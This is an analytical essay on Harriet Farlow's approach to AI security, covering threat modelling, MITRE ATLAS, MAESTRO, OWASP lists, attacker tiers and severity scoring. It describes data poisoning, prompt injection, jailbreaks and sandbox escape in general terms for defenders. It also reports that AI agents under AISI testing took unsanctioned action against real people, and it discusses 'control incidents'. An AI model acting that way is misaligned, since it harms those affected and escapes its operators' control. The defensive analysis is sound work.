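# Harriet Farlow on managing AI security risk in organizations

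## What Farlow means by AI security, and why she treats it separately

Harriet Farlow is an Australian specialist in AI security, the work of protecting AI systems from people who deliberately attack them. She joined the consultancy Deloitte in 2016 to work on defence data projects. After stints at Stanford, in Sydney and at a New York start-up, she moved to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, where she became acting technical director in the AI Hub, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*. She founded Mileva Security Labs in 2023, spoke on the main stage of the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, and published the book *Practical AI Security* in June 2026. She began a PhD in 2021, according to her speaker profile, Sessionize's *Harriet Farlow*, but it is unclear whether she has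 finished it. UNSW BusinessThink called her a candidate about two and a half years after she founded Mileva, while a booking agency's profile, Speakers Associates' *Harriet Farlow*, lists the degree as hers. The author note in her book is ambiguous, because it says she "holds" a master's and a bachelor's degree but only that "Her PhD is in adversarial machine learning". Mileva sells assessments, advice and training on the risks she writes about, so she has a commercial stake in whether organisations see those risks as a separate problem.

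The risks come from how developers build most current AI. They train a model by adjusting thousands or even billions of numbers (its weights) until its outputs on example data are right, instead of writing out the rules it follows. An attacker can tamper with the examples, craft an input that the trained model misjudges, or get a chatbot to reveal what its operator wanted kept private. Researchers call the study and practice of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

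### Security, safety and the 3 D's

In 2023, Farlow and Julie Banfield, then Mileva's chief technology officer, wrote a submission to the Australian government titled *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy*. It defines AI security as the technical and governance practices that protect AI systems from "deliberate subterfuge by an adversary", and uses AI safety to refer to dealing with harm from biased data or poor design. The difference is whether there is an attacker. For example, it is a safety problem if a hiring model marks women down because past recruiters did, but a security problem if an applicant hides text in a CV that makes the model rank them first.

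In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) draw much the same distinction between accidental harm and deliberate attack, and complain that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. Farlow has since broadened her definition of safety. In *Practical AI Security* she writes that safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, "whether through unintended behaviors, misaligned goals, or overreach". Misaligned goals, meaning aims that differ from what the people in charge intended, are not in her 2023 version.

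People also use "AI security" in ways Farlow doesn't intend. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a 2026 post submitted to the forum LessWrong and rejected by its automatic filter, is unsigned, but its author describes founding Mileva and working in the AI Hub, so it is almost certainly hers. The post lists three uses of the term: protecting AI systems from attackers, using AI to attack or defend other computers, and stopping foreign states from stealing models from the leading AI companies. Most of her work is on the first. She worries that fear of model theft will draw attention away from weaknesses in the AI that ordinary organisations are already deploying. The boundary is less sharp than the post suggests, since her book counts model theft among the things security protects against.

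In *AI Threats*, the third chapter of the book, Farlow sorts attacks into the "3 D's": disrupt, deceive and disclose. A disruption attack makes a system fail, for example by flooding a model's interface with requests until nobody else can use it. A deception attack makes the system give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. Farlow's own example was a 2024 talk, *On Your Ocean's 11 Team, I'm the AI Guy (or Girl)*, about getting past facial recognition and surveillance systems, for which she worked with Canberra's casino and used some equipment of her own. A disclosure attack leaks sensitive information about the model, its training data or its users. For example, someone might word a series of prompts so that a chatbot repeats private records from its training data.

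She then maps the 3 D's onto the "CIA triad", which cybersecurity professionals use to describe what they are protecting. Disruption threatens availability (the system is there when people need it), deception threatens integrity (nobody has tampered with the information), and disclosure threatens confidentiality (only authorised people see it). Farlow says she has both because the triad starts from the thing to protect, while the 3 D's start from the attack.

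The close fit complicates Farlow's case for treating AI security separately. If every attack on AI compromises a property that security teams already defend, the goals of the work haven't changed, and only how the attacks succeed and what stops them can be new. The 3 D's also overlap in practice. A hidden instruction in an email that tricks an AI assistant into forwarding its owner's files involves both deception and disclosure. The scheme works well for explaining the subject to newcomers, but specialists will want something more detailed, such as the draft taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released in November. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

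### Three accounts of how the field relates to cybersecurity

Farlow has described the relation between AI security and cybersecurity in three different ways. In the 2023 submission, she and Banfield call AI security "an extension of the field of cyber security". In the abstract for *Cyber security is a subset of AI security*, presented at the Black Hat MEA conference in December 2025, she predicts that cybersecurity will "soon" become one part of AI security, instead of AI security being one part of cybersecurity. In her 2026 book, *AI Threats*, she writes that "with our current technology" the two fields overlap like the circles of a Venn diagram.

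The 2023 and 2026 versions are close in practice, since both keep the methods of cybersecurity and add to them. They differ on whether any part of AI security falls outside cybersecurity. An example from the submission suggests that some of it does. A person wearing specially made glasses can make a face recognition system take them for someone else, without touching the network, a password or any code. But the two fields also overlap. *AI Threats* describes an ordinary software bug in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which developers use widely to run models. The bug let attackers hide malicious code in a model file so that it ran when somebody loaded the file.

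The Black Hat version is a forecast, so it is compatible with a statement about current technology. If AI ends up inside nearly every computer system, nearly every security problem will involve some AI, but that won't make each one an AI security problem. A thief who guesses a reused password and gets into a payroll database hasn't exploited machine learning, even if the company runs a chatbot on the same server. Farlow bases the forecast on a study of 91 recorded AI security incidents, but a collection of attacks on AI can't show that all other attacks have become attacks on AI. The talk's title also omits the word "soon" and puts the claim in the present tense, which contradicts the book.

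Her different audiences probably explain some of this. In 2023 she was asking a government to add a topic to its cybersecurity strategy, and the word "extension" suited that request. In the Black Hat abstract, she calls that version a "hot take." The book gives her considered position, which is the one worth testing.

### The five differences

Farlow's case for treating AI security separately assumes, mostly without saying so, that conventional security works because people can inspect a system, reproduce a fault, ship a fix, and draw a boundary around what they are defending. AI systems make this harder because, as she points out, they are hard to interpret, hard to patch, nondeterministic, very large and increasingly autonomous. She concludes that it is "practical to distinguish" AI security so that AI-specific risks get proper attention and tailored defences.

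Farlow illustrates the interpretability problem with a toy model that recommends wine. One of its layers has 64 × 32 = 2,048 weights, and reading them all wouldn't explain why the model suggested a red. The illustration is fair but incomplete, because the raw bytes of an ordinary compiled program are unreadable too. The difference is that the program was compiled from source code, in which people wrote each line for a reason, while the weights have no readable original. An auditor can check that nobody has altered the weights file since training, but can't tell from reading it whether the model learned something it shouldn't have from poisoned data.

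Farlow acknowledges that there are ways to reduce the problem. Developers can choose a model whose reasoning people can follow, such as a decision tree, though it may be less accurate. Researchers also use mechanistic interpretability, which traces the activity of neurons inside neural networks to work out how models reach their decisions. The premise still holds, but how opaque a model is depends on the model and on who is examining it. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity.

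The heading "Unpatchability" overstates what Farlow writes under it. She says teams usually have to retrain the model, add further defences, or deploy monitoring, and the last two need no retraining. In the LessWrong post she allows that a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) might deal with a leak, which takes minutes. Filters can also be turned on and off separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in its *Incident Report* that it can disable developers' built-in misuse filters to measure what a model can do without them. An operator can also limit what the model has access to, so that a successful attack gains less.

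Ordinary software doesn't always get patched either. In her chapter, Farlow cites the SamSam ransomware campaign, whose operators made $6 million in 2018 by exploiting flaws for which fixes had been available for more than five years. She also points out that SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form, was the top threat on a well-known industry list in 2003 and is still among the most serious.

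But that comparison supports her premise. A programmer can permanently close a particular SQL injection hole by keeping commands separate from data. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no equally clean way to separate them, so a filter makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't remove the underlying weakness. "Hard to repair at the root" would be a better label than "unpatchable", and with that change her premise is strong.

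Farlow's point about nondeterminism needs the most correction. She writes that AI systems can give slightly different outputs for identical inputs, and she attributes this to randomness in training. That randomness explains why two training runs produce different models, but a model's weights don't change once training is over, and a typical image classifier will give the same picture the same label every time. Chatbots vary mainly because operators have them choose each next word partly at random, and operators can turn that randomness down. Plenty of ordinary software is also unpredictable. For example, programs that do several things at once can fail or not depending on tiny differences in timing.

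The 2023 submission makes the point better, citing 2014 research showing that small, deliberate changes to an image can drastically change a model's output. Nobody can list in advance which changes will do that. With a chatbot, a prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth, so passing a test proves less than it would for a conventional program. NIST, NSA and CISA also write in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI) that the nondeterminism of AI agents and their capacity for autonomous action raise considerations beyond established cybersecurity practice.

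Scale is the weakest of Farlow's reasons for treating AI security separately. She means both the number of weights in a model and the spread of AI through a business. But large operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and email spread throughout the office decades ago. Shared weaknesses aren't unique to AI either. In 2021, a single flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, exposed a huge number of unrelated programs at once. Farlow rightly writes that a model's size amplifies the other difficulties, so size isn't a separate reason.

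Autonomy is a better reason to treat AI security separately, and it has become a stronger one as companies hand tasks to agents, AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps. Software has long acted without supervision, but mostly by following rules that somebody wrote down. An agent picks its own route to a goal, often with access to files, accounts and other programs, and an attacker who takes control of it gets the same access. Farlow proposes limiting each agent's "trust radius", the range of resources and actions it may use. This is the old security principle of least privilege under another name. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend it, along with restricted network access and a way to shut an agent down quickly. They link most of their technical advice to entries in the existing Cybersecurity Framework.

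Across the five differences, the weaknesses are often new while many of the defences are familiar. Farlow's argument supports giving AI its own tests and some of its own controls, run by people who understand how models fail. It doesn't show that an organisation needs a separate discipline to do this, and she sometimes comes close to agreeing. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, another unsigned 2026 post that is evidently hers, describes many of the challenges emerging in AI as "familiar security problems appearing in a new technological context". The post also discloses that its author runs an AI security course, and that many of the cybersecurity professionals she meets have paid to take it.

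### The case for absorbing AI into existing frameworks

NIST has worked out the rival view in the most detail. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is voluntary guidance that organises security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In December 2025 Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596, which adds priorities and considerations for AI to the framework's outcomes. They group these under securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. They assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity program, and they want AI risk managed inside it "alongside other systems, data and technologies".

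This view is a serious rival to Farlow's because NIST concedes most of her premises. Megas and colleagues write that AI behaviour and vulnerabilities tend to be more opaque and harder to predict and diagnose than those of other computer systems, and that some weaknesses are difficult to mitigate because they are inherent to the model or its training data. They still see no need for a new framework. NIST and Farlow disagree about what follows from these differences, and here NIST's approach has a practical advantage. A company that builds a second risk program for AI has to decide which team is responsible for the Transformers bug, a division that makes no difference to attackers.

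NIST has a credible plan for absorbing AI into its cybersecurity framework, but no finished profile by which to judge it. Comments on the draft closed on January 30, 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists issues participants raised that January, including governance challenges, the need for consistent AI terminology, and how stable the profile would stay over time. NIST held further working sessions in April and May. In November its project page, now headed *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments", with no later draft. NIST is taking the same approach to incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating NIST's existing cybersecurity response guidelines among the next steps.

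NIST also keeps a separate taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so in practice it combines one security program with specialised knowledge of AI. That is close to overlapping circles, and closer still to the "extension" that Farlow and Banfield described in 2023. Of her three accounts, only the Black Hat one really conflicts with NIST's work.

### When the agent is the source of the harm

Her distinction between security and safety has held up less well. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Under the 2023 definitions this was a safety matter, because no outside attacker had subverted or directed the agents, but for those affected it was a security matter. AISI is analysing it from both a cybersecurity and an alignment perspective.

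NIST, NSA and CISA classify such cases by the role the AI system played. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in what they call a control incident, the AI system is the source and acts in ways that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. The agencies don't treat text planted by an attacker to hijack an agent as the primary cause of a control incident, because the attacker instructed the agent. They accept that one event can be both kinds, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted. This works better than Farlow's 2023 distinction, which doesn't cover an AI that attacks on its own.

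Her book partly closes the gap. In *AI Threats*, a chapter about security, she tells defenders to enforce limits on behaviour in case misaligned agents pursue "unintended or unsafe actions". In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), researchers, several of them at Princeton, had argued for handling safety and security together. All this is hard to reconcile with Farlow's advice in the Black Hat abstract that security professionals should make AI security, not AI safety, their primary concern. Someone who notices an agent sending out company files has to cut off its access first and work out the cause later. The cause matters when choosing a fix, because better input filtering would help against a planted instruction but not against an agent that overstepped unprompted.

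## Threat modelling for machine-learning systems

A threat model is a structured account of a system's parts, what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how. Security teams use one to work out where an attacker could get in and what they could reach from there, so that they can choose defences in advance. Farlow builds one for an AI system in *AI Threats*. Joe Lopes, a security practitioner, calls this part a "threat-modeling masterclass" in *Review: Practical AI Security* (2026), though the book's later security chapters disappointed him.

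Farlow starts with the attack surface, meaning all the ways an attacker could try to enter or exploit a system. Someone could attack her phone, for example, by stealing it, tampering with a charging station, intercepting its Wi-Fi traffic, tricking her into installing a fake app, or exploiting an outdated operating system. Every new app adds to the attack surface, but she argues that an AI assistant adds a disproportionate amount because it takes in text, images and video, can open her files, and may one day operate her other apps as if it were her. How much it adds depends on its permissions.

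The method has six steps. A team sets the system's boundaries, lists its assets (anything of value, such as customer records or the model itself), and maps how data moves between the parts. It then lists the threats, ranks them by severity and probability, and recommends mitigations. Farlow wants people to act on the resulting report and update it regularly. She also expects the results to differ between organisations. For example, a small start-up that builds on GPT models through an interface will have a different threat profile from a multinational selling AI products to clients with strict security requirements.

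Farlow's worked example lists threats thoroughly but doesn't rank them, so a leaked password and a poisoned dataset look equally urgent. She leaves the ranking to the organisation as the next step and covers most of the defences in a later chapter.

### The two system diagrams

Farlow draws two diagrams to map the data flows. One shows a product whose users reach the model only through an API, an interface that programs use to exchange requests and answers. A user types a request into a web browser, which sends it to the API endpoint. The endpoint checks who the user is and what they may access, then passes the request to a generator, such as a language model, or to a component that searches a vector store. A vector store is a database that represents documents as numbers so that the system can find them by meaning. The answer goes back to the user.

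Farlow divides this system into zones by how much the organisation can trust what is in them. The user's side is low-trust because anybody could be typing. The API layer is medium-trust because the organisation has more control there. The database and the model behind the API are high-trust because, in her words, they "fall within our control".

The other diagram shows a company that trains its own image model. An ingestion service collects data from outside sources and stores it as training images. Engineers load the images into a Jupyter notebook, an interactive document for writing and running code, and train the model there. They save the trained model as a file, and a deployment component packages it with the code it needs. In production, a web server loads the file and answers users' requests, which arrive through a gateway. Administrators connect through a separate, tightly controlled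 machine called a jump host.

Farlow labels experimentation low-trust and production higher-trust, and a boundary separates the two. The saved model file crosses that boundary every time the company releases a new version, so production is only as trustworthy as the checks on the file.

### MITRE ATLAS and the six places

Farlow uses MITRE ATLAS for the list of threats. ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups attack techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. It also lists mitigations and includes case studies of how attacks have worked in practice.

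Farlow names 15 tactics, the same number as in the September 2025 release that MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes. She finds them powerful for people who already know ATT&CK, MITRE's older framework for conventional attacks, but hard for others to connect to an AI system. So she regroups them into six places where threats apply:

- Data: someone poisons the training data, or steals passwords that an engineer left in a notebook.
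- Model: someone crafts an input that the model misjudges, or copies the model.
- Supply chain: someone tampers with a code library or a ready-trained model before the company uses it.
- Infrastructure and runtime: someone floods the API with requests, or turns an ordinary user's access into an administrator's.
- Outputs: private information leaks through answers or logs, or staff act on a wrong answer without checking it.
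- Operators and governance: someone tricks an administrator, or an insider misuses access they already have.

This grouping makes it easier to decide where to put a control (a measure that prevents, detects or responds to a threat), because each place corresponds to parts of a diagram and usually to a team. It is less useful for showing what an attacker does next, which is the purpose of the ATLAS tactics. The groups also overlap. Poisoned training data appears under data, model and supply chain, so a team that counted entries would count it three times.

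ATLAS has grown since the release that Farlow's list matches. It had 33 case studies in September 2025, and EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, now counts 57 and a sixteenth tactic. Much of the new material is about agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models.

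Farlow suggests ATLAS for systems without agents and another framework, MAESTRO, for systems with several agents. This advice doesn't cover a company with a single agent that reads email and books meetings. Such a company can now start with ATLAS, so this part of Farlow's advice is out of date.

### Following poisoned images through the pipeline

Farlow spreads the effects of poisoned data across her six groups, so it helps to follow one case through. A manufacturer might train a model to spot cracked parts in photographs, using some images from outside the company. Someone could then add pictures of cracked parts labelled as undamaged.

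The ingestion service accepts the bad images because it isn't configured to check them. This is the best place to stop the attack, since they are still separate from everything else. In its draft list of machine-learning risks, OWASP (2023), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, recommends validating data before training and having more than one person label it.

If the images get through, they go into storage and then into the notebook. Restricting who can change the stored images would stop someone adding more, and an automatic check for sudden shifts in the labels might expose the ones already there. After training, the engineers should test the model on photographs they collected and labelled themselves and kept out of the training set, because a test set from the same poisoned source would be corrupted in the same way. Even a clean test can miss the problem because, as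 Farlow warns, some manipulations show up only under very specific triggers.

The engineers then save the model, and its weights now reflect what it learned from the bad images. A digital signature on the file would reveal later tampering but not the bad training data, so the company should also record which images it used to train each version. It can then find the bad images later and retrain the model.

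Before approving a new model for deployment, a second person should compare it with the current one on the same parts. Once the server loads the file, the model starts passing cracked parts. Inspectors who check a random sample by hand can catch this, and the company can go back to the previous version while it investigates.

The attacker did not have to break into production, because the company installed the compromised model itself. The gateway, the encryption and the jump host could all have worked perfectly and still not prevented this.

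### Checking the OWASP tags

Farlow tags each threat with entries from three OWASP Top 10 lists, for machine learning, language models and generative AI. This is a common practice that lets colleagues look up a risk under a shared name. Many of her tags don't match what OWASP published.

Farlow's machine-learning tags are the ones that differ most from OWASP's lists. Only supply chain attacks have the same number in OWASP's draft. The numbers for data poisoning and evasion (which OWASP calls input manipulation) are swapped, so a colleague who looks up her number for poisoning will find advice on screening the inputs to a trained model, which does nothing about corrupted training data. Six of her ten names, including insider threat and bias failures, aren't on OWASP's list at all. OWASP still describes the list as a draft that changes frequently, so she may have used a different version.

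The language-model and generative AI lists that Farlow treats as separate look like two editions of one list, with the second partly misremembered or reworked. Her language-model tags appear to come from the 2023–24 edition. They put sensitive information disclosure sixth, its position before it moved up to second in 2025, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]*. Her generative AI tags put it second and begin much like the 2025 edition, but they end with inadequate monitoring and overreliance instead of misinformation and unbounded consumption (using up computing resources without limit).

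OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 risks for LLM applications in August 2026, two months after Farlow's book. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data or model poisoning. The other five are unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vector stores, and poor handling of the model's outputs. Farlow couldn't have used this edition, but readers should. It also maps its risks to ATLAS, according to OWASP's announcement (2026).

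Two differences affect the threat model. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third in the new edition, but Farlow uses the tag only once in her example, for human operators who manage passwords and scripts. She also has no tag for weaknesses in vector stores, though her API diagram includes a vector store and OWASP had added that risk in 2025.

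A risk can rank high on the list without causing many recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would miss the top ten if OWASP ranked by incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. The lists are useful for checking whether a team has forgotten something, but the team still has to rank the risks itself.

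### MAESTRO and systems of several agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a fault can spread in ways that a diagram of a single model won't show. Farlow recommends MAESTRO for these systems. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and divides a system into seven layers.

Farlow illustrates the layers with an example from OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which her resource list misdates to 2024. The example applies them to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In MCP, a model works through a client program, which sends requests to servers that offer the tools and data.

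| MAESTRO layer | What it covers in MCP | Threats Farlow reports |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The models that MCP connects | One false output leading to others; inconsistent requests |
| Data operations | Information retrieved through MCP servers | Manipulated search results |
| Agent frameworks | MCP itself, with its tools and prompts | Misused tools; impersonated clients; insecure communication |
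| Deployment infrastructure | Servers and communication protocols | Exposed account details; badly secured servers |
| Evaluation and observability | Logging and monitoring | Missing or manipulated logs |
| Security and compliance | Permissions, access control and governance | None listed separately |
| Agent ecosystem | MCP's role in joining different models and platforms | Rogue servers posing as legitimate ones |

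The security and compliance layer runs through all the others, and the agent ecosystem layer is meant to catch problems that arise when layers interact. MAESTRO is most useful for finding these problems. For example, a rogue server might feed an agent a false document, which leads the agent to misuse a tool, while poor logging hides the sequence. A team that examined each layer alone could judge every one acceptable and still miss the problem.

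The example lists what can go wrong with a protocol, so a company would still have to add its own tools, permissions and data. An MCP server that looks up train times and one that can make bank transfers might face the same listed threats, but the second needs much tighter limits.

Farlow calls MAESTRO widely used in industry and government. In her book's acknowledgments, she thanks Ken Huang, who introduced MAESTRO in 2025, for reviewing the entire manuscript. Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* reports his case for the framework, which rests partly on how hard AI models are to explain and audit. Huang holds senior roles at the Cloud Security Alliance and has applied MAESTRO to MCP in Huang and Chen (2025), *A Primer on Model Context Protocol (MCP) Secure Implementation*.

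Huang was well placed to catch mistakes in Farlow's account of MAESTRO, but less likely to ask whether readers need it. The chapter credits the framework to the Alliance without mentioning him. Farlow's recommendation isn't independent evidence that MAESTRO works better than the alternatives, though nothing in the MCP example suggests that it is a bad choice.

### Who the attacker is

A threat model also has to identify who might attack. Farlow takes five tiers of attacker from a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting model weights. Each tier describes the resources behind an operation.

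| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, for several days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied expertise, for a year | $10 million |
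| Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public, for years | $1 billion |

Insiders share a tier with criminal syndicates because their access and knowledge make up for their small budgets.

The choice of tier changes which parts of the diagram a team can rely on. Against an amateur, the manufacturer with the crack-spotting model can concentrate on its gateway: login checks, limits on requests and prompt software updates. A disgruntled engineer is already past the gateway and can edit the training images directly. To stop that person, the company needs to require a second approval for changes and keep logs that the engineer can't alter. Against a state's top-priority operation, the company can't safely assume that its high-trust zone is secure, because the attacker may have compromised a software or hardware supplier.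 Few manufacturers could afford to defend against that, and most have no reason to try, but one that makes parts for fighter jets might.

RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and, with expert advice, estimated which tiers of attacker could carry out each one. They judged eight of these likely to be out of reach for the lower three tiers but feasible for at least one of the top two.

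Those estimates cover only the theft of weights from the most advanced models. RAND deliberately left out training-data poisoning and prompt injection that doesn't lead to running code. Farlow presents the tiers as a general guide without mentioning this limit. The descriptions of people and budgets still apply to other attacks, but RAND's judgements about what each tier can do don't. For example, an attacker who can add pictures to a public collection that the manufacturer uses might need very little money.

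### Companies that rent their models

Lopes complains that Farlow assumes for almost the entire book that teams build and train their own models. He argues that companies that only call GPT or Claude have different concerns, which lie in the architecture around the model. He wanted to know how to connect a chatbot safely, how to log and filter its inputs and outputs, how to protect a vector store from poisoned data, and how a firewall for a language model works. He says the book covers almost none of this.

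Farlow's API diagram is a partial answer. It includes the login check, endpoint and vector store that such a company has to protect, and she lists unchecked inputs, leaked instructions and flooded endpoints among the threats. *AI Threats* also briefly discusses sandboxing, which means confining an agent to the files and resources it is allowed to use, and warns that an attacker could break out of a badly configured sandbox. Lopes is therefore too harsh when he says she leaves sandboxing out.

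On the whole, though, the diagram supports his complaint. It puts the model in the high-trust zone because the organisation controls it, but a company that rents a model doesn't control it. Most of the threats Farlow then describes involve the notebook, the saved file or the jump host, which such a company may not have. She considers an attacker who breaches the maker of the vector store's software, but she doesn't explicitly consider one who plants a false document in the store. The closest she comes is mentioning manipulated retrievals in the MCP example. Her publisher's page, however, promises threat modelling for systems that retrieve documents from such a store.

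OWASP also shares Lopes's emphasis in its 2026 advice on prompt injection. As Infosecurity Magazine reports, OWASP tells teams to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

Farlow's method can handle this if the company adds another boundary to the diagram, between its own API layer and the supplier's model, and treats the model's answers as untrusted input. A customer-service chatbot should then be able to retrieve only the records that the logged-in customer may see, and a person should approve any refund it proposes above a set amount. The company can't check how the supplier trained the model, so it has to address that risk when it chooses a supplier and negotiates the contract.

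## Judging how severe and how likely an attack is

Ranking the threats in a threat model requires estimating how much harm each attack would do and how likely it is. Security teams often multiply the two estimates. An attack that has a 5% chance of happening this year and would cost $200,000 has an expected loss of $10,000. An attack with a 0.1% chance and a cost of $10 million has the same expected loss, though a small company might survive losing $200,000 but not $10 million.

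Farlow thinks the likelihood of attacks on AI is neglected compared with their severity. MINT's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*, a page from the Australian National University research group that supported her project, also says there is "much research into severity" but very little into likelihood. The page describes AI as "really easy to hack", but an easy attack can still be rare if nobody gains much from it.

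### Scoring severity

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. Flaws that score 9 or above count as critical, and Farlow writes in *AI Threats* that there were nearly 30,000 of these in the past decade. She finds four factors hard to apply to AI.

| Factor | What it measures | Farlow's difficulty with it |
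|---|---|---|
| Exploit maturity | How well developed and available the attack method is | AI attacks come mostly from research, change fast and lack standard tools |
| Transferability | Whether the attack works on many targets | Small differences between models can stop it working |
| Privileges | What access the attacker needs beforehand | Many attacks need only public or API access |
| Complexity | How hard the attack is to carry out | It varies with the model, the data and the computing power required |

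Her objections to maturity and transferability are sound, although transferability isn't a CVSS metric. The closest thing in version 4.0 is an optional field for whether an attacker could automate the attack across many targets.

Privileges are less of a problem than Farlow suggests, because the privileges an attack requires can be rated "none" in CVSS, which fits a stranger typing into a public chatbot. Agents are a harder case because an attacker who hijacks one gains its access without needing any beforehand. Attacks on AI also vary in complexity, since crafting an image that fools a classifier can take expertise and computing power, while typing a prompt takes neither. Ordinary attacks vary in difficulty too, which is why CVSS includes complexity as a factor.

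Farlow also wants scores to reflect human oversight. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its decisions, as when a fraud detector flags a payment and an employee decides whether to block it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. CVSS has a field for whether a victim must do something, such as open a file, but none for whether a reviewer could stop the attack. Since the same model might have a reviewer in one company and not in another, oversight belongs among the adjustments that CVSS lets each organisation make.

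Her other addition is "noisiness", the number of attempts an attack needs before it works. Researchers usually report the related attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. A low rate can be misleading because an attacker may be able to try many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt gets past a chatbot's restrictions 2% of the time and that each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. If the operator suspends an account after ten failures, that chance falls to about 18% per account.

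Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter that catches one version of a prompt may catch every version, while an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Farlow treats quiet attacks as more severe because they are harder to detect. This makes sense when failure has serious consequences for the attacker. Someone trying to fool a casino's face recognition, for example, may get only one attempt before a guard intervenes. The reasoning is weaker for a public chatbot if nobody is tracking failed attempts. Farlow also overstates the problem when she writes that current scoring doesn't capture noisiness at all. CVSS 4.0 has a field for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, including those that may need several launches. But the field has only two values, so it can't distinguish a 2% success rate from a 50% one.

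Farlow points readers to a scoring system built for AI, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which started in 2025. Her description suggests that it covers AI systems in general, but OWASP designed version 0.8 for agents, so it wouldn't suit the manufacturer's crack-spotting model. The calculation starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and also uses a ten-factor agentic risk score, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations. In mid-2026, the security company Spektion still described AIVSS as early-stage and at version 0.8.

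The arithmetic is also questionable because CVSS scores are ranks, so the gap between 2 and 5 isn't necessarily the same size as the gap between 4 and 7. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the guide to a tool based on the system, makes this point, and the tool sorts scores into bins instead of calculating with them. OWASP notes the problem in its own document but still calculates with the scores. A team can reasonably use the result to decide what to fix first, but an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

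As with MAESTRO, Farlow's recommendation isn't fully independent. Her reviewer Ken Huang published the release notice, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), and OWASP drew on MAESTRO to write the document.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, also proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the rating grades jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Ease of deployment is close to exploit maturity, which Farlow found hard to pin down.

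### The likelihood project

For conventional flaws, a team can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a publicly catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. A poisoned dataset or a chatbot that leaks its instructions usually has no catalogue number, so it has no score in that system.

Farlow and Tania Sadhani, a researcher at Mileva, set out to fill this gap. The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, gave the project $50,000. Seth Lazar of the Australian National University and Tim Lynar of UNSW Canberra advised them. In *Episode 14* of their podcast, Farlow and Sadhani released an interim report with part of the dataset and asked listeners for better data. They announced the final report in the episode *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?*, which the podcast directory CastFox dates to August 4, 2025.

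According to Farlow's Black Hat abstract, the team spent a year searching incident databases, adding detail to the 91 AI security incidents it found, and trying different statistical models. A seminar notice from MINT describes the modelling as Bayesian, meaning it starts with an estimate and revises it as evidence comes in.

In an invented example, a company guesses that a system like its own suffers one successful attack every 20 years, and gives that guess as much weight as 20 years of observation. It then learns that 40 similar systems ran for a year without an attack. A standard Bayesian model combines the two into an estimate of one attack in 60 system-years, or about 1.7% a year. This estimate depends heavily on the initial guess, and the company could calculate it only because it knew how many systems had not been attacked.

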